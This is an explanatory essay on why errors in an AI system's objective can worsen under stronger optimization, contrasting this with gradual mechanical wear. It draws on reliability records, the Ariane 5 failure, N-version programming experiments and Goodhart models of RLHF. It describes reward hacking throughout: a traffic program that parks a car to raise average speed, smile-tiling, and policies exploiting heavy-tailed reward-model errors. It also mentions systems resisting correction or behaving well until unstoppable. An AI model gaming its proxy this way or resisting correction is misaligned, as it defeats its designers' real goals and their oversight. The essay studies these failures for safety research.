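# Why errors in an AI's goals can worsen as optimization gets stronger, while worn parts decline gradually

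## Worn parts and wrong goals: the basic contrast

Engineers expect parts to wear out, so they design machines to keep working safely, though less well, as parts fail. AI safety researchers have argued since the 2000s that a mistake in an AI system's goal, by contrast, may do no visible harm while the system is weak, then cause harm once the system gets better at finding ways to reach that goal.

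The pump has a bearing that holds its turning shaft in place. Over years of use the surfaces of the bearing roughen, friction rises, and the pump draws a little more electricity to move the same amount of water. A maintenance crew can follow the loss on the power bill and fit a new bearing when the loss is worth the trouble. (Some bearings do seize without much warning, so the slow decline is a typical course and not a law.)

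The traffic controller is a program that steers an automated car where an on-ramp joins a highway. Its designers want short journeys, but they tell it to maximize the average speed of all the cars. A weak program learns to merge smoothly, which serves both goals. But the program can raise the average further by never merging. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty cars are on the highway at 100 km/h and the automated car is on the ramp. If it merges at 70 km/h and the others slow to 90 to let it in, the average is 89. If it stops on the ramp for good, its passenger never arrives, but the others stay at 100 and the average is 95, with the stopped car counted as zero. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the same behaviour in a traffic simulation, where small neural networks merged and larger ones stopped the car. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes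 a similar simulation in which the average speed rises while the commute time of the cars on the ramp grows without end.

### The basic terms

Short journeys are the *true objective* here, meaning what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. Average speed is the *proxy*, the measurable goal or reward that the program optimizes. A difference between the two is a *misspecification*. Pan and colleagues sort misspecifications by how they arise. Designers may include the right goals but weight them wrongly, as when they care about both commute time and carbon emissions but give emissions too little weight. They may use a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as speed instead of commute time. Or they may measure too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and can push congestion onto local streets it doesn't monitor.

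*Optimization pressure* is how hard a system pushes a given proxy, for example through more training steps or a search over more candidate plans. *Capability* is what a system is able to do. The two often rise together, and Pan and colleagues combine them into "optimization power", the range of policies (ways of acting) that the system can effectively search. A larger network, longer training, finer control of the car and better sensors all count towards it. Pressure and capability still need separate names because capability can grow while people repair the proxy. For example, a traffic program that becomes more capable while its goal is corrected will manage traffic better.

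*Wear-out* is a rise in a part's chance of failing with age or use. A *design fault* is a mistake that is present in every copy of a product from the start but shows only under certain conditions. Carnegie Mellon's software engineering slides *Design for Robustness* (2024) give the example of the 1993 crash of Lufthansa flight 2904. In the slides' simplified account, the designers wanted reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, to be available only on the ground, and the software used turning wheels to detect that the plane had landed. On a wet runway the wheels failed to turn, so the software blocked the pilot from engaging reverse thrust, and the plane ran off the runway and crashed. No part had worn out, and the program did what its specification required.

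A wrong goal is a kind of design fault. The aircraft's fault appeared only in rain, but a fault in a goal may appear without any change in outside conditions. The traffic program parks the car once it searches well enough to find that option, even if the road and the weather stay the same.

A system has *graceful degradation* if it is designed to keep working at a reduced but safe level when parts fail. Carnegie Mellon gives the example of a self-driving car with a camera and a lidar, a laser range sensor. When one sensor fails, the car leaves a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, and when enough fail, it shuts down safely. This kind of fallback starts only when a part fails, and in the traffic case every part is working.

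### Two curves

The pump loses efficiency as it ages, while a fixed traffic program on an unchanged road does not get worse over time. The program's error appears only when its results are plotted against optimization pressure. As the pressure increases, the proxy score keeps rising because the optimization directly raises it. The true objective may rise with it at first, then peak and fall. *Over-optimization* is the range past that peak, where a higher proxy score goes with a lower score on the true objective.

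The two axes are less separate than they look, since a crew that overloads a pump also wears out its bearing sooner. The larger difference is that an operator can see a bearing's decline, because the readings get worse along with the pump. Past the peak of the wrong-goal curve, the proxy score improves while the thing the operator wants gets worse, so anyone who judges the system by that score will think it is doing better than ever.

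Neth draws these two lines in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, and gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter, and the true value of a situation is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. The proxy counts only x, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure.

At the start, x and y are both 3, the true value is 6, and some resources are unused. Raising x alone to about 3.58 uses up those resources and increases the true value to 6.58. After that, x can rise only if y falls. When x reaches 4, y has dropped to 2 and the true value is back at 6. At the end, x is about 4.25, y is zero, and the true value has fallen to 4.25, even though the proxy rose at every step.

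The outcome also depends on the details of the example. If the process starts from x = 2 and y = 2 instead, it ends in the same corner, which is now slightly better than the initial value of 4. But if x again rises first, the true value passes through 6 on the way, so the proxy did harm only if the end is compared with the peak rather than the start. The floor under y matters too, because without it the true value would keep falling. Neth also gives a case in which the true value never falls. The limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y, so putting everything into y maximizes both.

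Goodhart's law is the economists' observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The essay *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that maximizing a proxy does no more for the true objective than maximizing the true objective itself would, which is a tautology. The second is that maximizing the proxy eventually makes the true objective fall. This need not hold for every pair of proxy and true objective, so whether the true objective peaks and then declines has to be established case by case.

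### Where the concern arose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early statement of this worry in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006). The chapter discusses a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky replied that a weak machine with this goal can produce smiling faces only by doing the tasks people set it. A vastly more intelligent one, with its own advanced manufacturing, might cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles, because that would produce more of what the recognizer counts as smiles. The system would appear to work throughout development and fail afterwards, with no change to its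 goal.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that Yudkowsky had confused one particular kind of neural network with reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means. In the exchange around that reply, Hibbard also objected that the story combines general success at intelligence with an absurd failure in the one part of the system that recognizes people. This objection is fair, because greater capability can improve the recognizer as well as put more optimization pressure on it. If the recognizer improves along with everything else, the proxy gets better too, and the system need not end up making smiling pictures. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the recognizer staying fixed, or at least improving more slowly than the planning.

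Yudkowsky later restated the argument in general form on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Write V for the true objective, on a scale where zero is the result of never running the system at all, and U for the proxy. Let π₁ be the policy that scores highest on U among the few options open to a weak system, and π₂ the one that scores highest among the many options open to a strong system. What Arbital's *Context disaster* calls "more options, more problems" is then the case in which

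E[V | π₁] > 0 but E[V | π₂] < 0,

where E stands for the expected value. U is the same in both. In the weak system the best available way to make people smile may be to do good work for them, and in the strong one it may be to give them heroin.

The target of this argument was an objection that the philosopher John Danaher had summarized: rigorous testing in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is safe before anyone releases it. Arbital's answer compares testing to drawing from a barrel. Draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about later draws from the same barrel, and none about a different barrel, though the contents may be similar. An engineer who runs a hundred bearings to destruction is drawing from the barrel that matters, provided that the test conditions match those of use. Tests of a weak AI system draw from the options that a weak system can find. That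 leaves open how similar the barrels are, which is an empirical matter, and the argument does not settle it. (The page also discusses systems that behave well on purpose until nobody can stop them. That requires a system that understands its overseers, which simple over-optimization does not.)

By then the worry had also become part of a research programme. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which they published as a book chapter in 2017. They divided the work into three parts:

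- *Highly reliable agent designs*: how to build a system that dependably pursues whatever goals it has, including in situations its programmers never imagined.
- *Error-tolerant designs*: how to make sure that people can still correct the system, given that early systems will contain mistakes.
- *Value specification*: how to give the system the right goals, probably by having it learn them, since writing out human intentions in full looks hopeless even for simple tasks.

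Error tolerance is needed mainly because value specification may fail at the first attempt. It differs from fault tolerance in the usual engineering sense, which means acceptable service from a system with faulty components. Soares and Fallenstein ask that people be able to change a system with a wrong goal, rather than that the system keep working at a reduced level. They expected changing it to be difficult because a capable system may have reason to resist.

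Soares and Fallenstein's agenda includes a small, real example of a search finding an option that nobody had planned for. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm arrived at a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have produced this design. Soares and Fallenstein also argue that a system intelligent enough to know what its designers meant would not necessarily adopt their purpose. Humans understand that natural selection favoured sex because it leads to reproduction, yet they use contraceptives. This example does not establish how often systems deliberately trained to follow intentions will understand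 a purpose without adopting it.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the same institute, supplied the arithmetic in his 2018 post *Optimization Amplifies*. It starts with random numbers that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that a single draw exceeds 4 is about 0.003 percent (the post's figure of 0.006 percent counts both tails). The chance that the largest of 10,000 draws exceeds 4 is about 27 percent, and with a million draws it is close to certain. A search for extremes can therefore be expected to find events that are rare enough to ignore in an ordinary sample.

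Garrabrant's other example shows how a tiny, fixed error in the target matters more as the amount of search grows. One search draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. A second search does the same with 0.501, an error of 0.002. With ten draws, the first search keeps a number near 1 about 51 percent of the time, and the second about 49 percent. With a thousand draws, the figures are 93 and 7 percent. With ten thousand, the first search practically always keeps a number near 1, and the second a number near 0.

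The example is designed to be sensitive. Both targets are close to a tie between two opposite extremes, whereas moving a target from 0.300 to 0.302 would change almost nothing. The example shows that strong optimization can turn a negligible error into an opposite result, but not how often real proxies are close to such a tie.

Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, turned the same concern into a test for proposed designs. A design is robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on the system being too weak to do harm. One way to check is to imagine that the system fully maximized whatever it is optimizing, and ask whether the result would be acceptable. A design is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the system being strong enough, though Garrabrant hoped only that a weaker system would "fail gracefully". The relative strength of a system's parts also matters. If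 one part proposes plans and another looks for flaws in them, strengthening only the proposer may produce plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Garrabrant allowed that such robustness is very difficult to achieve, and that people may have to rely on systems without it and take care not to push them too far.

Garrabrant's fallback only makes sense if people can tell how much optimization is too much, and that depends on how harm changes with optimization in real systems. Does the harm from a fixed error in the goal grow as optimization gets stronger, or do the arguments rest on specially chosen examples? Where the harm does grow, can designers still make a system with a flawed goal degrade gracefully, falling back to something reduced but safe?

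## What failure records of machines and software show

The pump with its slowly roughening bearing fits the common belief that machines become more likely to fail as they age. Maintenance records support this belief for fewer kinds of equipment than most people would guess. Some of the worst failures on record happened while every part worked as designed, because the design was wrong.

### Failure rates and age

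Engineers measure ageing by the *hazard rate*, the chance that an item surviving to a given age will fail in the next unit of time. For a 90-year-old person, this is the chance of dying within the year, whereas the number of people who die at 90 also depends on how many reach that age.

A widely used formula for the hazard rate h at age t comes from the Weibull distribution, which bears the name of a Swedish mathematician:

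h(t) = (k/λ) · (t/λ)^(k−1)

Here λ sets the time scale (about 63 percent of items have failed by age λ, whatever the value of k), and k, the shape parameter, determines how the hazard rate changes with age. If k is 1, the exponent is zero and the hazard rate is constant. If k is 3, doubling the age multiplies the hazard rate by four. If k is 0.5, doubling the age cuts it by about 29 percent. The rate usually falls because some items in a batch were defective and failed early, leaving the sound ones behind, not because items improve with use.

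In the *bathtub curve*, the failure rate starts high because of defects, falls to a low and steady level for a long period, then rises as equipment wears out. Maintenance planners long believed that most equipment followed this curve, and they scheduled overhauls just before the final rise.

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report for the US Department of Defense, describes what United Airlines found when it plotted failures against age. The curves fell into six patterns, which Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns* explains. WBDG, an online guide to building engineering, lists United's figures alongside those of two later studies. The numbers below are percentages of the items studied.

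| Pattern | Hazard rate as the item ages | United Airlines, 1968 | Sweden, 1973 | US Navy, early 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High, then flat, then rising (the bathtub) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | Flat or slowly rising, then rising steeply | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| C | Slowly rising, with no clear wear-out age | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| D | Low when new, then a quick rise to a flat level | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| E | Flat throughout | 14 | 15 | 42 |
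| F | High when new, then flat or very slowly rising | 68 | 66 | 29 |

Patterns A, B and C show ageing, but only 11 percent of items at United followed them, and 6 percent had a definite age when wear-out began. Piston aircraft engines typically followed pattern B, turbine engines pattern C, and electronic equipment pattern F.

The exact split does not carry over to other equipment, since the Navy found ageing in 23 percent of items and the Swedish study in 8 percent. WBDG misleadingly gives the remaining 77 to 92 percent as the share of *failures* that were random. The figures count items, so one that fails every week counts the same as one that fails every ten years. The remaining items' failures are also not all random, because in pattern F, the largest group at United, the risk is highest when the item is new.

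According to WBDG, simple, single-piece parts often fail more as they age, especially where they are subject to metal fatigue or friction. A complex item such as a pump contains many of these parts, each with its own typical life, and repairs leave it with parts of mixed ages. Its failures are therefore spread out over time, and the pump's overall failure rate can stay nearly constant even though most of its parts are ageing.

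### Gradual loss in a single part

A hazard rate describes a population, whereas the claim that worn parts decline gradually is about individual parts. The hazard rate can therefore be flat even when each part declines gradually. Suppose grit gets into one percent of a factory's bearings each month, regardless of their age, and a bearing with grit in it grows rougher for three months and then fails. After the first three months, the hazard rate is flat at about one percent a month, yet a crew could measure three months of decline before every failure. Conversely, metal parts under repeated stress may have a steeply rising hazard rate even though each carries its full load until it snaps.

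United's figures don't contradict the pump example, but they change the maintenance advice drawn from it. WBDG reproduces a test in which engineers ran thirty identical ball bearings until they failed. The bearings' lives varied so widely that no fixed replacement age would have worked well. In the grit example, a crew that replaced every bearing after two years would mostly throw away good ones, while one that measured vibration monthly would catch every failure in time.

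Nowlan and Heap list four tasks that a maintenance schedule can contain. Mechanics can inspect an item for signs of a coming failure, rework it by a set age, discard it by a set age, or look for failures that the crew hasn't noticed. Rework usually makes sense only for items with a clear wear-out age. For most complex items it does little good, and it can do harm, because taking apart a machine that runs well brings back the early failures common in new machines. Inspection works only if there is a detectable sign of the coming failure, early enough for someone to act.

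Maintenance works mainly because many failures give warning, but it can only restore what the designers provided. The U.S. Army Materiel Command's *Guide to Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1985) states that "Maintenance cannot correct design deficiencies".

### Backup units and shared faults

Where neither inspection nor scheduled replacement helps, WBDG's decision chart leaves three options: redesign the system, accept the risk, or install redundancy, meaning extra units that can do the job if one fails. The case for redundancy is that the units are unlikely to all fail at once. Suppose each of three units fails once in 1,000 uses, and any one of them can keep the system going. If the failures are independent, meaning that one unit's failure doesn't make another's more likely, all three fail together with probability 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or once in a billion uses.

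If one in a hundred of each unit's failures comes from a fault that all three share, that fault alone disables all three once in 100,000 uses, or 10,000 times the rate in the first calculation. A fourth unit would make it a thousand times rarer for all the units to fail independently, but it would not reduce failures from the shared fault. When backup units fail together because of a shared fault, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*.

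Mechanical parts wear out fairly independently. Two bearings from the same factory rarely fail in the same minute, so one can carry the load while a crew replaces the other. Identical copies of a program share every design fault, so an input that triggers a fault in one copy will trigger it in every copy that receives the same input. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt and colleagues (1991) attribute the high reliability of redundant hardware to independent wear-out and say that redundant software can't be assumed to benefit in the same way.

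### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, carrying two identical units that measured its orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition began, both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the units as still healthy when they switched off.

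The software in Ariane 5's inertial reference units came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before launch and produced meaningful results only while the rocket stood still. The engineers of the earlier Ariane rockets had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

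The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never grew that large, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number no longer fitted. As its specification required after any such error, the software reported a failure and stopped the processor. The backup unit stopped first and the active one an instant later, for the same reason. As it failed, the active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer used as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

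The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that their values were either physically limited or far from the level that would cause an error. For the velocity variable, that assumption was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

The board traced the shutdown rule to a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure". Stopping a unit makes sense when its hardware breaks at random, because the backup almost certainly still works, but when the error is in the design, the same rule shuts down both units. The board said the computers could have kept sending their best estimates instead, and recommended that no sensor ever stop doing so.

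A better test would probably have caught the error. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Simulations of the whole flight used software models instead of the real units. In the terms of Arbital's comparison, the years of successful Ariane 4 flights were draws from a different barrel, so they didn't show how the unit would behave on Ariane 5. The fault had been in the code all along without getting worse, but it caused a failure only when the unit flew on a faster rocket.

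### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Both Ariane units ran the same program, so an obvious remedy is to have separate teams write separate programs. In *N-version programming*, which researchers proposed in the 1970s, N teams work from one specification, all their programs run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer. Some systems use only two versions and treat disagreement as an alarm. Swedish State Railways did this around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Both methods fail when the programs make the same mistake.

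Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a simple missile-defence program that takes in radar points, checks fifteen conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

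Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to a recalculation in *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code. This happened 1,255 times, about a hundred standard deviations more than expected. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

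The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. The common faults appeared at both universities, so they can't be explained by students having been taught in the same class.

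Voting still cut the failure rate by a factor of about seventeen. A later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three programs together. If the programs had failed at the same individual rates but fully independently, a majority vote among three would have failed only about once in a million tests. The actual rate, about once in 25,000, was more than thirty times higher.

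The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their studies. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to that problem and did not claim that N-version programming is useless. Their critics, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults before the test. In reply, Knight and Leveson cited a NASA-led study of twenty programs from four universities, which used a development method close to the critics' own. Failures in that study were also not independent, although grouping the programs in threes cut the failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. Knight and Leveson have the better evidence on independence, since the critics had not tested for it.

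Knight and Leveson also reported that programs could fail together without containing the same mistake. Faults in quite different parts of two programs sometimes caused failures on the same inputs, because of what the programs had to compute for them. So if some cases are hard for everyone, having different programmers write the programs won't reliably make them fail on different inputs.

AI coding agents have since made it easy to write many versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents running models from several companies. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical error. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they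 used the circle that passes through all three, which is too big when the points form a long, flat triangle.

Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 across all possible groups of three. Much of that gain came from one program that failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. No group failed more than 419 times, and in each of the three languages there were 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed. Voting apparently removed errors made by only one program but not those shared by several.

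Testing cannot show how much protection remains in the most critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish that failures are independent at the failure rates such systems need. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion uses requires about three billion uses without a failure.

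### What a search adds to a design fault

In everyday service a design fault can look just like a random breakdown. A program that never changes and receives random inputs fails at a constant rate, which is pattern E. The difference appears when several units run side by side, because random failures and wear mostly affect one unit at a time, while a design fault affects them together. Design faults can do this in hardware too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. For both machines and programs, it is therefore sounder to distinguish design faults from random or wear failures than to go by speed of decline, since many machine parts fail without any slow decline.

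A wrong goal is a design fault, like those in the Ariane code and the students' programs, but it comes with an optimizer whose search can select the cases where the fault matters. Nobody chose Ariane 5's trajectory because it would overflow a variable. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, and the average program failed on about one in 1,400 of them. If someone instead searched through random inputs for one that made the program fail, the chance of finding one would be about 50 percent with a thousand inputs and 99.9 percent with ten thousand. The program would be the same, but how often it failed would depend on how many inputs someone searched.

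An optimizer searches for inputs that trigger a fault only if the fault improves its score. For example, a program might look for good launch trajectories and score them in simulated flights with the real Ariane units connected. Any trajectory that triggered the overflow would end in a crash and a bad score, so the program would avoid it, and more search would make the system safer.

An error in the score itself has the opposite effect. The search tends to keep a plan that the proxy rates too highly, as average speed does with the car parked on the ramp, because the error counts in the plan's favour. If the proxy rates a good plan too low, the search passes it over, and the designers may never learn what they missed.

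## What mathematical models predict when a flawed objective is optimized harder

A search that favours overrated plans does not always end with bad ones. The student who comes top in an entrance exam was probably lucky on the day, and is probably also good. How much of a top score is luck depends on what kind of mistakes the exam makes, and the same is true of a proxy. Mathematical models of a fixed proxy under growing optimization pressure give four different results:

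- *Overstated gain*: the true objective keeps rising, but by less than the proxy score.
- *Levelling off*: the true objective rises and then stops, while the proxy score keeps climbing.
- *Return to the start*: the true objective rises, peaks and falls back to the level of a system that nobody optimized.
- *Net loss*: the true objective falls below that starting level.

Over-optimization occurs when the value to people rises and then returns to its starting level, and usually also when it ends below that level. Only the second outcome leaves people worse off than if they had never run the optimizer.

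### Errors that behave like noise

Overstated gain is easiest to see in *best-of-n* selection, which generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose each candidate's true value is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The candidate selected from 100 then has an average proxy score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. For the candidate selected from 10,000, the averages are 5.45 and 2.72. Because true value and error have the same distribution, error makes up half of the selected candidate's score on average. The larger search therefore finds a better candidate on average, but the proxy overstates its value by 2.72 instead of 1.77.

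*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule for independent normal errors. The real share of the gain is the square of the correlation between the proxy and the true objective, which is 0.5 here. For large searches, the total gain grows in proportion to √(2 ln N), where N is the number of candidates. The paper describes the rest of the gain as pure gaming that grows without bound. The real gain also grows without bound, and the ratio between the two stays fixed, so in this model extra search is inefficient but never harmful.

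El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that, with normal errors, the correlation between proxy and true objective among the top-scoring candidates falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the true objective keeps rising anyway. The proxy becomes useless for ranking the best candidates against each other, but they are still much better than the rest.

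Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the true objective. Let a be the variance of the true objective, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is negative if the error tends to be high where the true objective is low. If the two are jointly normal, the candidates that score above a high threshold m have an average true value of about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m.

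With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as before. It is always positive if the true objective varies more than the error does, which Majka and El-Mhamdi assume. Otherwise it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so the true objective falls steadily as the proxy score rises. But that proxy was negatively correlated with the true objective from the beginning, and a test on ordinary candidates would have revealed this. A jointly normal model never produces a peak followed by a decline. In Arbital's terms, the barrels of the weak and the strong system are alike, and testing works. Over-optimization that surprises people requires errors with a different distribution.

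In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simplest example, the average true objective rises and then levels off as selection gets stricter. The true objective is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless, meaning that errors above any given value exceed it by the same average amount. Suppose the error averages 0.2. Keeping only candidates whose score (true objective plus error) is above 1, roughly the top fifth, raises the average true objective from 0.5 to 0.81. Raising the threshold to 2 or 10 leaves it at 0.81, because beyond 1, stricter selection finds only larger errors. If the error averages 1 instead, the average true objective never exceeds 0.58.

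### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are common enough to dominate the highest scores. More exactly, as x grows, the chance of an error greater than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function e^(−tx) with t > 0. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed.

The next table compares two kinds of independent error. In both cases, the true value follows the standard bell curve. The first error follows the same curve, and the second exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. The second has the smaller standard deviation, 0.87 compared with 1.

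| Candidates kept | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

Mild selection works about equally well with either kind of error, so testing at that level would not show which kind is present. Under strict selection, the heavy-tailed error largely determines which candidates score highest. An error of 10 occurs once in a thousand candidates and a true value of 10 practically never occurs, so almost every candidate that scores above 10 has an ordinary true value and a huge error.

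Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this return to the start happens whenever the error is independent of the true value, heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above, and sufficiently heavier-tailed than the true value. "Catastrophic" in the title refers to optimization producing no gain in true value.

For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for when to stop optimizing. If the correlation between proxy and true objective is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the rule limits selection to no fewer than the top 49 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough, since in the heavy-tailed example above it would mean keeping 87 percent of candidates, although keeping only the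 top tenth works well.

Selection can push the average true value below its starting level only if the error depends on the true value. If the two are independent, a better candidate needs less luck to pass any given threshold, so selection may fail to favour good candidates but can't favour bad ones.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers of language models often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. To keep errors in the reward model from doing much harm, developers penalize the language model for moving far from its starting behaviour. They measure the distance by *KL divergence*,

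D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer x and P(x) is the new model's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Training maximizes the average proxy score minus β times this divergence, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its start.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty fails if the starting model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed. For any target average score and any divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target without exceeding the divergence. It does so by very occasionally giving answers with extremely high scores. Suppose that 1/x³ of the starting model's answers score above x. A new model could give answers that score above 1,000 one time in a hundred, and behave as before the rest of the time. Those answers average 1,500, so the mean score rises by about 15, with a divergence of only 0.15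 nats. If the model instead gives answers that score above a million, one time in 100,000, the mean rises by the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If scores followed a standard bell curve, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

The true objective barely changes in these examples, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. This assumes that the true objective is light-tailed, so that rare answers can't change its average much. So a small KL divergence is no evidence that a high score reflects a gain in the true objective.

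Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but training may never find them. They think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow, in which case the true value could also improve. They also prove that if the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty.

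Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the larger with seven billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in most of these tests, but the result was ambiguous for the larger model on random strings. They then searched directly for inputs that the larger model scored too highly. Using the best one in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model.

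Evidence from two models and one search method can't rule out rarer and more extreme errors. A reward model that reads texts of limited length can give only finitely many scores, so their tail can't be infinite, but the scores may still look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach, which is what matters here. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and one of its experiments had to add heavy tails artificially. The paper also proves that bounding Rényi divergence, a stricter measure of distance, limits how far the proxy score can rise under a class of heavy-tailed errors. That class excludes power laws such as 1/x³, and the limit applies only to the proxy score, so it does not guarantee any gain in the true objective.

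Experiments on reward models have measured over-optimization, which should not occur if errors are both light-tailed and independent, because the favourable theorem would then apply. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, meaning that the answers that fool the reward model most also tend to be poor.

### Errors that depend on the true objective

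Even without heavy-tailed errors, stronger selection can lower the average true value if the size of the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value follows the standard bell curve and the proxy is exact except for candidates with a true value between −1 and 1. For those, the proxy adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so the average error is zero at every true value. Candidates that score above 1 on the proxy have an average true value of about 0.74. For those that score above 4, the average is only about 0.32, because mediocre candidates with large positive errors far outnumber excellent ones at that threshold.

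With still higher thresholds, the average slowly rises again towards 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the highest scores go mostly to candidates at the top edge of the noisy range. It never exceeds 1, whereas with an independent error it would grow without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence does not change the outcome when both the goal and the error are light-tailed. They prove this for jointly normal variables, but this example shows that it does not hold for light tails in general.

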